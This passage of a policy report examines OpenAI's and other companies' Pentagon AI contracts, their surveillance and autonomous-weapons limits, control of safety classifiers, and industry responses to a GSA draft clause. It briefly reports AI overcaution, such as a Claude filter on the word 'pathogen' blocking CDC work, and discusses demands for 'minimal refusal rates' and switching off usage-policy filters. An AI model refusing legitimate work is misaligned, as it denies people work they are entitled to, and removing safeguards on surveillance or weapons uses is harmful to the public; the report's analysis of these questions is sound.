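The February text's surveillance terms mostly list existing law. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work. It must also follow its own directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose. For domestic policing, the contract relies on the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in law enforcement, and other applicable law. The text also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implies that constrained monitoring is acceptable.

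Critics quickly noticed that "private information" might not include data that anyone can buy. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and on 2 March OpenAI published an amendment. Under it, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, and "understands" this to prohibit deliberately tracking or monitoring them with commercially acquired personal information. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

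Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the amendment but not yet signed it. In September OpenAI said its signed agreement reflected its restrictions, including the one on mass domestic surveillance. The amendment is the most important published term because it goes beyond current law on purchased data.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, but the company did not quote contract language to support this. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said he did not believe the provision was in the contract. He reasoned that excluding those agencies would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic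 partly funds, but his reasoning does not depend on that connection.

The cloud restriction keeps the models off "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as drones. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so its models could not power one. This is a stronger barrier than a written promise, but a model in a data centre can still rank targets or relay orders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in which one team planned to use OpenAI models to translate voice commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said the work complied with its usage policy.

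OpenAI's case rests mainly on its control of the technical safeguards. The company says it retains "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers that check how people use the model, and it refuses to supply models without safety training. But this discretion is hard to reconcile with permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the published text does not establish which term prevails. NSPM-11 made this conflict worse in June by telling agencies to make sure that no supplier could prevent the use of AI they depend on. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the agreement in response.

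These safeguards also took time to reach the networks they were meant for. In early May, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's tools were not yet running on classified networks, according to a Bloomberg News story reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that even for unclassified work, the Pentagon did not add ChatGPT to its approved tools until 31 August, after months of security testing.

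### What the released contracts add

Government records released in September make it possible to check parts of OpenAI's account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The records cover contracts, each worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as later amendments. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

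An amendment dated 27 February confirms that OpenAI will embed engineers with the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. It describes their job as helping government staff install and use the system. The amendment supports OpenAI's claim that its people will be close to the work, but makes them sound more like technical support than inspectors. A section called "System Oversight" might give them or the company further powers, but the government redacted all of it. The released Google and xAI records have no such section, though this is weak evidence of a difference because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

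Another document raises doubts about who controls refusals. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of the contract labelled P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate record shows that both parties signed a version with that label on 6 February. OpenAI replied that the released text was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the text was the final signed version, but withdrew that confirmation within hours.

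OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. Whether OpenAI ever agreed is unresolved. Even if it did, the later agreement of 27 February may have replaced the clause. If OpenAI's version is right, the episode supports its approach, because it accepted lawful use and still negotiated away a demand to weaken its safeguards.

The 2025 contracts also made all four developers advisers to the Pentagon. The developers agreed to comment on its AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own models, and they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. A developer knows things about its model that a buyer would struggle to find out, so this advice could prevent mistakes. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report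 on the risks of their own products. She wanted independent assessments instead.

### What the other companies accepted

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits "lawful operational use" on secret and more highly classified networks and mentions no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some of the companies were still finalising details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026). OpenAI told AP (2026) that its agreement was the one it had already announced.

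None of the other seven companies appears to have published its contract, so accounts of their terms come from the press and officials. The most detailed accounts concern Google. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes contract wording reported by The Information, a technology news site. According to the quoted clause, Google's system is "not intended for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of their targets, and the Pentagon "should not" use it for either. The clause attaches the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control", but it is unclear whether this applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the clause would accept mass surveillance that a person supervises.

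Under the reported contract, Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, but Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that undisclosed parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. He read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Experts also told Nolan that "should not", the reported wording of Google's limits, imposes no enforceable obligation, so the Pentagon might not breach the contract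 by ignoring them.

Google defended the deal in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), calling access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It also said it remained committed to a public and private "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google does limit what its own engineers build. It withdrew from a drone-swarm contest, which The Next Web read as drawing a line between selling general-purpose AI and building particular weapons, but the withdrawal does not restrict how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

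Nvidia reportedly accepted even fewer limits. A person familiar with its agreement told Bloomberg News that the company would impose no usage policy or licence restrictions beyond what US law and the Constitution require. The source said the deal covers work on autonomous weapons and commits the Pentagon to respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights, but the deal does not clearly provide for monitoring, according to Advisor Perspectives' reprint. The deal concerns Nvidia's Nemotron models, not its chips, according to the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. Customers can run Nvidia's open models on their own machines, so the company would have little practical control over their use whatever the contract's terms.

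Lewin said that xAI, which SpaceX now owns, had, like OpenAI, accepted a contract with references to existing law and "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". He did not say what the mechanisms were. There is no public account of any specific limit for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle or Reflection. Amazon offered a general statement of support for the military, and Microsoft declined to comment. Microsoft had told a court in March that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance, but it is unknown whether its agreement reflects this.

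AP reported that one unnamed company had secured a clause calling for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Michael, the Pentagon official, told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" and that the companies had different views on them. OpenAI's request for common terms therefore does not seem to have produced a common standard. The Pentagon may have offered OpenAI's terms to every company, with some settling for less, or it may never have made that offer. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for all eight contracts and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms that it withheld from Anthropic.

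### Whether citing existing law adds a limit

Most of OpenAI's February text consists of promises to follow the law, which add little where the law is permissive. Lawfare argued that defining limits by reference to the law leaves the Pentagon to interpret them.

OpenAI answered that existing law "heavily" restricts domestic surveillance by the Pentagon, and that officials had made clear that they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. But the company may have overestimated how much the law restricts the Pentagon. When someone asked on X whether the contract would allow analysis of commercially available data at scale, OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the Pentagon as one of the agencies collecting such data.

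The March amendment is a better answer because it explicitly names purchased data. Critics then objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies have long treated information about Americans as "incidental" when they gather it while targeting foreigners, and a former Pentagon official called the wording a "get out of jail free card". Without the qualifier, a single record collected by accident could put the Pentagon in breach, so there is an innocent reason to include it. A definition of surveillance would have addressed that problem more precisely, but the published text has none. Carson doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases as surveillance.

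OpenAI also replies that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if it later relaxes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means lawful at the time of use. Mulligan said OpenAI had meant the law as it stood at signing, but Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* replied that contract law does not usually work that way.

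The published wording supports OpenAI only on the testing requirement, which cites a dated version of Directive 3000.09. The ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to what Pentagon policy "requires", without giving a date. The difference could soon matter because NSPM-11 ordered a revision of the directive. If the new version weakened testing, OpenAI could plausibly insist on the 2023 standard, but its argument would be weaker if the revision reduced the human role in using weapons. Even a successful freeze would only preserve current law, including its gaps.

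### Whether the only remedy is to leave

OpenAI said that if the government breached the contract, it could terminate "as with any contract", but that it did not expect to need to. Other contractual remedies would probably not help much. When the federal government breaks a contract, courts generally award money rather than order it to comply, and a developer would struggle to show that misuse of its model had caused it a financial loss.

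Terminating the contract would also hurt OpenAI, which would lose the revenue and might face the kind of retaliation that Anthropic did. Vague terms make a threat to terminate less credible, because the company could not be confident that a court would find a breach. Altman seemed to accept the limits of OpenAI's influence. The Intercept, citing CNBC, reported that he told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

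OpenAI replies that its other safeguards should stop a forbidden use before termination becomes necessary. It says running the models in its own cloud deployment lets it "independently verify" compliance, though whether it can do so on classified networks is a separate question. The reply is reasonable as long as OpenAI controls the safeguards. Google could not rely on it as much, because it has reportedly agreed to change its settings on request, and Nvidia could hardly rely on it at all.

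Outsiders would need to see the full contract to judge how much control OpenAI has. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only publishing it would clear up the company's claims. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but later wrote that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language".

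## Firms that say elected government alone should set the limits

Several of the Pentagon's newer suppliers and their investors think a company should not set these limits, but should deliver a product that works and leave decisions about its use to Congress, the courts and the chain of command, which runs from the president through the defense secretary to commanders in the field. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons and drone maker Anduril, applies this view to defense companies in general. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analytics company Palantir, applies it to the Pentagon but not to domestic agencies.

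### The case from democracy

Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes Luckey as saying that anyone who wants defence companies to set limits beyond those in law is "effectively saying you do not believe in this democratic experiment". He said this would lead to a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy. He holds this view whoever is president. He also seems willing to accept government restrictions on his own business. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he supported Trump's crackdown on defence contractors, which covered share buybacks and dividends and may have gone against Anduril's interests. He said the public should be able to impose "whatever restrictions they want" on companies that depend on public money.

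Luckey's argument treats two kinds of obedience as the same. A company can obey every government ban on selling to foreign buyers and still decline to sell its own government a product for a particular use. The argument is more convincing when the government has no other supplier.

He also made a practical argument, which applies even if every company's limits are sensible. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he warned of a "patchwork" in which planners must check each operation and tool against "five different companies' versions" of the limits. A shared standard would solve that problem, but Luckey would presumably want the government to write it. He was less absolute about the limits themselves, telling Axios that a more tactful negotiator could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies". Still, he would have punished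 Anthropic even more forcefully than the Pentagon did.

Investors at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs Anduril, make a related argument about competence. *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (Hoffman, 2026) quotes David Ulevitch, who runs the firm's fund for defence and industry, saying he would not want to be the person the military calls before it acts on a command. He said the alternative was to trust elected leaders, laws and "lots of oversight". Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, asked why a start-up's founders would know more about geopolitics than the State Department. In The a16z Show's *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026), he added that "nobody has more rules than the U.S. government" and that any breach would leak to the press immediately.

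The last claim is too confident. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden's leak exposed the details in 2013, and a federal appeals court did not rule the programme unlawful until 2015.

### Where Karp draws the line

Palantir CEO Alex Karp told Mathews that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI because China, Russia and Iran will build the same tools (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*, 2026). He said he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew those countries would not build them. His argument therefore depends more on foreign competition than on who has the right to set the limits.

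Karp is "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and he thinks technology companies should agree on them through a consortium. That is close to what Luckey calls corporatocracy, since executives would decide what those agencies could do with their products. Karp argues that the Pentagon is different because it faces foreign enemies and had no plans to use these models domestically. But the line between military and domestic agencies is blurred, since the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has bought Americans' phone location data.

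Karp has also given companies a more self-interested reason to cooperate. According to Fortune (2026), he warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also failed the military, the government would nationalise its technology. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Gruber (2026), argued similarly that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. Both are predictions about how the state would use its power. A company could be naive to resist the state and still be within its rights, and Robert Wiblin, who defends Anthropic, separates the charge that it was naive to pick this fight from the charge that it acted undemocratically.

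All these speakers have money at stake. The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, so Anthropic's limits also restricted what Palantir could offer. The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* points out that Andreessen Horowitz's other co-founder now sits on a Pentagon board while the firm holds stakes in Anduril, Shield AI and other companies that depend on the department's decisions. The speakers' support for the argument is therefore weaker evidence of what a disinterested expert would think, though the argument could still be right.

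Elon Musk's companies have acted on the same view without publicly explaining it in any detail. xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems in February and did not respond to Axios' request for comment (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). Musk posted that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization", according to the Russian state agency TASS, but the post gives no reason why government should set the limits.

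### The Pentagon's argument

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI, made the democratic argument in February in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and the department complies, he said, so no company should add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He accepted some technical safeguards, saying "We want guardrails", but wanted them "tuned for military applications".

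He later conceded part of Anthropic's case, saying in The a16z Show's *Emil Michael* (2026) that surveillance laws "maybe" should be updated. But he said a company that acts on its own because the law is behind has taken it upon itself "to kind of be God". On autonomous weapons, he pointed to 40-page internal directives, which support his argument less well than a statute would because they are only Pentagon policy.

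His second argument was that Claude might be unreliable in combat. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the department's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes. Military commands responsible for the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific and South America were using the model and had no second supplier. He said that if it were designed to shut off when a user broke the terms, it could stop in the middle of an operation and put lives at risk, though he described this as a theoretical possibility. Gairola (2026) quotes him asking for a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

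Michael tested Anthropic's limits with hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while its personnel sleep. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to aim a defence. He said Anthropic granted an exception for the first case and suggested for the second that he call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called his account "patently false". SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* traces the argument over autonomy to Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that would put weapons in space.

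These examples show why some weapons must act without waiting for a person, but they involve shooting down drones and missiles, not the harder case of weapons that hunt people. Anthropic said in February that it would allow missile defence, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts many defences against objects from needing senior review. Michael made a better, more general point when he told Pirate Wires that he could not foresee every exception for a department of three million people. Any fixed exclusion might block a use that both sides would have approved had they thought of it in time.

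The third argument is speed. In the January strategy, the Department of War (2026) told staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy also calls for new models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Michael argued that China was stealing American models and removing their guardrails, so limits on the Pentagon alone would put it at a disadvantage against the same technology. That is a strong reason not to fall behind, but the strategy gives no evidence that imperfect alignment is the smaller risk. The balance of risks would also depend on the use, because an error in a supply forecast does much less harm than an error in choosing a target.

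### The oversight that would replace suppliers' limits

Military AI can still have limits when government alone sets them. Luckey told Axios that the Pentagon was right to make sure that the chain of command, not a company, is responsible for the use of force. In a 2025 interview with CBS, he said all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch that lets an operator intervene. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said the military was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

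Palantir sells some of the tools for this oversight, including access controls and audit logs that help an agency catch employees who misuse data. Mathews also describes an ethics hotline for staff and a privacy and civil liberties team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who build protections into the products. Civil liberties groups still accuse Palantir of helping the government surveil people, and some of its own employees have criticised its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

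The main checks work in different ways, and in each case somebody inside the executive branch could weaken them:

| Check | What it does | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Restrict which staff can open particular data or tools | The agency that sets the permissions |
| Audit logs | Record who did what, so that investigators can trace misuse | The agency that keeps the logs and decides who reads them |
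| Weapons testing | Shows how a weapon performs in realistic conditions | Pentagon leaders, where only policy requires the test |
| Legal review | Asks whether a weapon can comply with the law of war | Officials who appoint or dismiss the lawyers |
| Commanders' accountability | Lets the military punish people who give or follow unlawful orders | Superiors who decline to investigate, or a president who issues a pardon |

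### Whether officials can be trusted to restrain themselves

Access controls and logs work well against a rogue analyst. They do much less when the agency head has approved the use, because the people who read the logs report to that person. The same problem affects the other checks, and Hegseth has weakened some of them. His January strategy listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and it created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In 2025 he dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half.

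Defenders of government control can point out that the board cannot waive a statute and that Congress must be notified of waivers of Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 also promises "rigorous oversight", including testing. Freedberg reported that two former Pentagon officials, Jack Shanahan and Michael Horowitz, saw more continuity in NSPM-11 than its rhetoric suggested. But Shanahan, who founded the military's Project Maven, warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

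Another reply is that a company's limits are no more permanent than the Pentagon's. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and a new chief executive or a large enough contract could lead it to drop the rest. Voters and Congress at least have formal ways to reverse a bad government policy. This is a persuasive argument for giving elected government the final say, but it depends on Congress knowing what the agencies are doing and being willing to act. Until both are true, removing a supplier's limit removes a check without replacing it.

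The military's interests also protect the public better in some cases than in others. Commanders want weapons that hit the right target, since a weapon that misidentifies people may kill their own troops, but an agency has no such reason to limit its use of a surveillance system that works perfectly.

### Whether suppliers know too much to stay silent

Developers have usually seen their models fail in ways that buyers have not. The Internet Governance Project argues that companies have more detailed information about their systems than governments do and are often quicker to add guardrails. It also warns that loose rules encourage automation bias, the tendency of operators to defer to a machine. Operators might then still give formal approval while fewer of them exercised independent judgment.

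Supporters of this position reply that knowing a risk does not give a company the authority to decide whether to take it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes a hypothetical weapon that could stop a drone swarm almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. The developer may be best placed to estimate that chance, but whether to accept it depends on how many people the swarm would kill and what other defences are available, which commanders know better. On this view, the developer should disclose the failure rate and let the military decide.

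Technical safeguards can also go wrong because developers don't know the customer's work. The Internet Governance Project says, for example, that a Claude restriction triggered by the word "pathogen" impeded work at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It thinks the Pentagon has a legitimate worry that a similar restriction might block a military task.

Michael himself wants developers to use their knowledge in other settings. In June he told a Washington Post event that they have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was talking about releasing models that could help hackers, not about limits on the Pentagon.

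Disclosure works only if the two sides can discuss actual uses, because a developer cannot warn that a model is unreliable for a task it doesn't know about. Yet Michael said it was alarming that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude played a part in the Maduro raid, and he accused the company of seeking classified information. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* quotes Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who saw no reason to be upset by such a question. She said the technology "fails in unpredictable ways" and hoped the company was asking how to help the military use it safely. Engineers with security clearances could discuss this without giving their employer a veto, and the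 Pentagon's 2025 contracts already made the developers advisers on the risks of their models.

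## Trade associations and the case for predictable procurement rules

Trade associations lobby over how the government buys AI: what a contract may require, how much a supplier must disclose, and what happens in a dispute. They have largely stayed out of the argument over who should decide how the military uses it. Their members disagree about red lines, but they can agree that a company should know the rules before it signs a contract.

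### Whom the associations represent

Companies that took different positions in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon can belong to the same trade association. MeriTalk's *GSA’s Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector* lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Oracle as members of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), and Palantir, Google and Amazon Web Services as members of the Alliance for Digital Innovation (ADI). *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle as members of the Business Software Alliance (BSA). Anthropic refused the term "any lawful use" and Google accepted it, so an association that includes both would struggle to take a position on it.

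Many members are not frontier developers. BSA's list includes Adobe, Salesforce and Zoom, which sell business software and often build other companies' models into it. Such firms have more reason to worry about having to answer for a model they cannot control than about what the Pentagon might do with one. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) represent the views of a wider group of companies, which sell commercial products and services of all kinds to federal agencies.

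### What they said about the two memoranda

SIIA welcomed President Biden's NSM-25 in October 2024. In a statement by Paul Lekas, its head of global public policy, the association praised the memorandum for pursuing national security "while upholding rights and democratic values". It supported making the AI Safety Institute the main government contact on the safety of frontier models, and argued that this job belonged in the federal government and needed proper resources. It also welcomed the promise of federal help in protecting companies' infrastructure and intellectual property from foreign interference.

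The endorsement placed little burden on SIIA's members because the memorandum's limits applied to agencies, not suppliers. SIIA did not discuss any individual prohibition in its statement. Still, the statement is evidence that an association of companies selling AI to the government did not consider limits on government use bad for business.

No other major association appears to have issued a comparable statement on NSM-25, and none seems to have commented publicly when NSPM-11 replaced it in June 2026. The silence is hard to interpret because most members would want the faster purchasing that NSPM-11 promised, but its termination rule was the kind of open-ended penalty that the associations had opposed three months earlier.

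### The letter of 4 March

Five days after Hegseth announced Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation, SIIA, BSA, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote to President Trump asking him to reconsider. In their letter, *Advancing American AI Innovation* (2026), the groups said they represented hundreds of technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) named Google and Apple among those companies.

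The letter's signers objected to the penalty, arguing that treating an American company like a foreign adversary would discourage innovation, undermine the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad and help China export its own. They wrote that their concern was the precedent "rather than the treatment of any one company", and the letter did not name Anthropic or mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. They recognised that the Pentagon has "unique requirements for military integration" and applauded much of the administration's AI policy, including its new guidance on buying AI.

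The trade associations asked the president to use "established procurement and statutory processes" instead, but did not list any. Their letter says existing procurement lets agencies choose the right product, resolve disputes and keep several suppliers in competition, so that the failure of one does not cripple national defence. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from a competitor, let the contract expire or terminate it. Any of these would have removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems. A supply-chain risk designation also affects a company's business with other contractors, which alarmed firms that did not object to "any lawful use".

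The letter's predictions are difficult to test. Eight companies had reached agreements with the Pentagon by 1 May, so the designation did not scare off the largest suppliers. But they may have been more willing to sign because they had seen what happened to Anthropic, and the number of agreements doesn't account for any start-ups that decided not to bid. The argument for keeping several suppliers is stronger, and Michael made much the same point about the Pentagon's reliance on Claude.

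### The draft federal clause

A copy of the letter went to Edward Forst, who heads the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs shared purchasing contracts for the federal government. Two days later, GSA published a draft clause that would apply the Pentagon's position on lawful use to those contracts. It intended to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Although GSA is a civilian agency, the Pentagon also places orders through its contracts.

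GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required each contractor to grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA said this would not require retraining a model or altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer would therefore have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have left a trained refusal in place. The draft did not make clear whether the supplier would be in breach if the model then refused.

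The word "irrevocable" would have mattered as much as "any lawful". OpenAI says it can terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government breaks the terms, which would be much harder for a supplier that had granted an irrevocable licence. But the draft's last paragraph allowed the agency and the contractor to revise the licence by mutual agreement in an individual order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have changed that term.

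Other provisions gave the government more oversight of the product. Contractors had to provide a way for people to oversee the system and intervene, summarise the steps it took to reach an answer, and report within seven days any change that weakened its safety guardrails. Agencies could test the system at any time against their own benchmarks, without disclosing them. The draft also barred foreign AI components and gave the government ownership of anything a contractor customised for it, including fine-tuned models (existing models given further training for a particular job).

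GSA first allowed two weeks for comments. It extended the deadline to 3 April at industry's request and dropped the clause from its planned contract update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

### What the associations accepted and what they rejected

The associations accepted some obligations. TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) called the draft's 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents workable, because it resembled what defence contractors already do, and asked GSA not to shorten it. BSA agreed that the government has a legitimate interest in owning its own data. Both wanted GSA to rely on FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services against a common baseline so that each agency need not repeat the work. FedRAMP already requires incident response, continuous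 monitoring and third-party assessment.

The trade associations asked for ordinary commercial licence terms. TechNet pointed out that developers charge for computing and usage over time, so a one-off, fully paid licence makes little sense for a service that runs on their servers. It also feared that agencies could copy and store the system itself. TechNet seems to have misread the draft, which uses "fully paid-up" and "copy, store" to describe the contractor's right to handle government data. The government's own licence covered using the system and connecting it to other systems, but it was royalty-free, so the worry about pricing had some basis. NetChoice (2026), an association that campaigns for free enterprise online, also urged GSA to narrow the licence.

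These objections are commercial. TechNet defended suppliers' usage limits as a way to manage security, pricing and infrastructure, and did not present them as protection for the public. BSA later asked GSA to delete "irrevocable" because it conflicts with standard contracting practice. ARI, a policy group outside the industry, expressed "grave concerns" about the licence in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

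The ownership terms drew more detailed criticism. TechNet warned that the definition of government data might cover system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, including those that control its safety behaviour. BSA gave the example of a company that improves fraud detection for all its customers and makes small adjustments for an agency. If the government owned the adjustments, the company might be unable to offer the improvement to anyone else. BSA wanted the government to own only work that companies had developed exclusively for it and at its expense.

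Suppliers also disliked the tests. TechNet argued that terms such as "truthful" and "neutral" are hard to measure, and that a company cannot fix a failure if the agency keeps the benchmark secret. ADI proposed a duty to make "reasonable efforts" at truthfulness, because a language model's output is probabilistic. SIIA suggested that agencies benchmark a model at the start, share the results and work with the supplier on improvements.

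The associations also opposed several disclosure requirements. TechNet argued that documenting how a system makes decisions and revealing internal test methods would expose trade secrets. It also objected to building tools that would let agencies keep detailed records of how a system processed their data, which it said would add costs beyond what FedRAMP requires.

TechNet and ADI both warned in their filings, in almost identical words, that contractors would have to "build and maintain a parallel, government-only product", which suggests that they shared a draft or a source. Several associations making the same point may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

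### Why commercial firms hesitate to sell to the government

Commercial AI companies run one service for all their customers on shared infrastructure and update it continuously. If a government contract requires different data handling, logging or ownership, the company must either change the service for everyone or maintain a separate version for the government. A separate version is expensive because fewer customers share its cost, and it will probably receive new features later. Agencies could then pay more for older technology.

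A contractor also often depends on companies that have no contract with the government. A software firm that builds a model into its product has usually accepted the developer's standard terms and cannot rewrite them. Under the March draft, it would still have been responsible for the developer's compliance. The Coalition for Government Procurement, which by August called itself the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

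Defence work adds to these problems. A supplier to the Pentagon may have to accept uses that its employees oppose, on networks it cannot see into. Since February it has also had to consider whether a disagreement with the Pentagon could damage the rest of its business. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere may find it cheaper not to bid.

Congress has tried to make such work more attractive. Federal law gives preference to commercial products that meet an agency's needs, and Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, simplifies the terms for buying them. TechNet also cited section 1824 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which limits the government-specific clauses that contractors must pass on to subcontractors selling commercial products. In TechNet's view, the GSA draft would have brought back burdens that Congress had just tried to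 remove.

The warning that suppliers will leave is more credible for small companies than for large ones. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI all belong to at least one of these associations, and all agreed to lawful use for the Pentagon's classified networks. They could negotiate their own terms and spread the legal costs over a large business. A start-up would more likely get the standard clause. TechNet itself argued that new AI companies are the least able to depart from their normal terms.

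### What became of the clause

GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June, less than two weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the new licence covered only the purposes and work defined in each contract or order. Crowell's comparison of the two drafts does not mention the ban on policy-based refusals, which matters to a developer at least as much as the licence does. The Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in a summary of its comments and asked for a phased introduction and clearer scope (PSC, 2026).

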